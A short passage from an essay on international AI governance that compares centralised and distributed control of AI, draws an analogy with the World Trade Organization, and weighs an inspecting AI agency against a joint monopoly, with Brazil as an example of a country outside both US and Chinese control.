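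*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold those who control it to account and challenge their decisions. Governments could therefore agree on common rules for AI without owning it jointly. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that governments have largely centralised the rules of trade in the World Trade Organization, though companies in its member countries still compete. An AI agency could likewise set limits and inspect projects in several countries without running any of them. If Davidson and colleagues are right about single suppliers, this arrangement would be safer than a joint monopoly, provided the inspectors could keep up with the projects.

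It would still leave countries such as Brazil looking for a centre of AI development that the US government could not control. For now, the only one close to the frontier is in China, and Brazilians cannot vote out either the Chinese or the American government.
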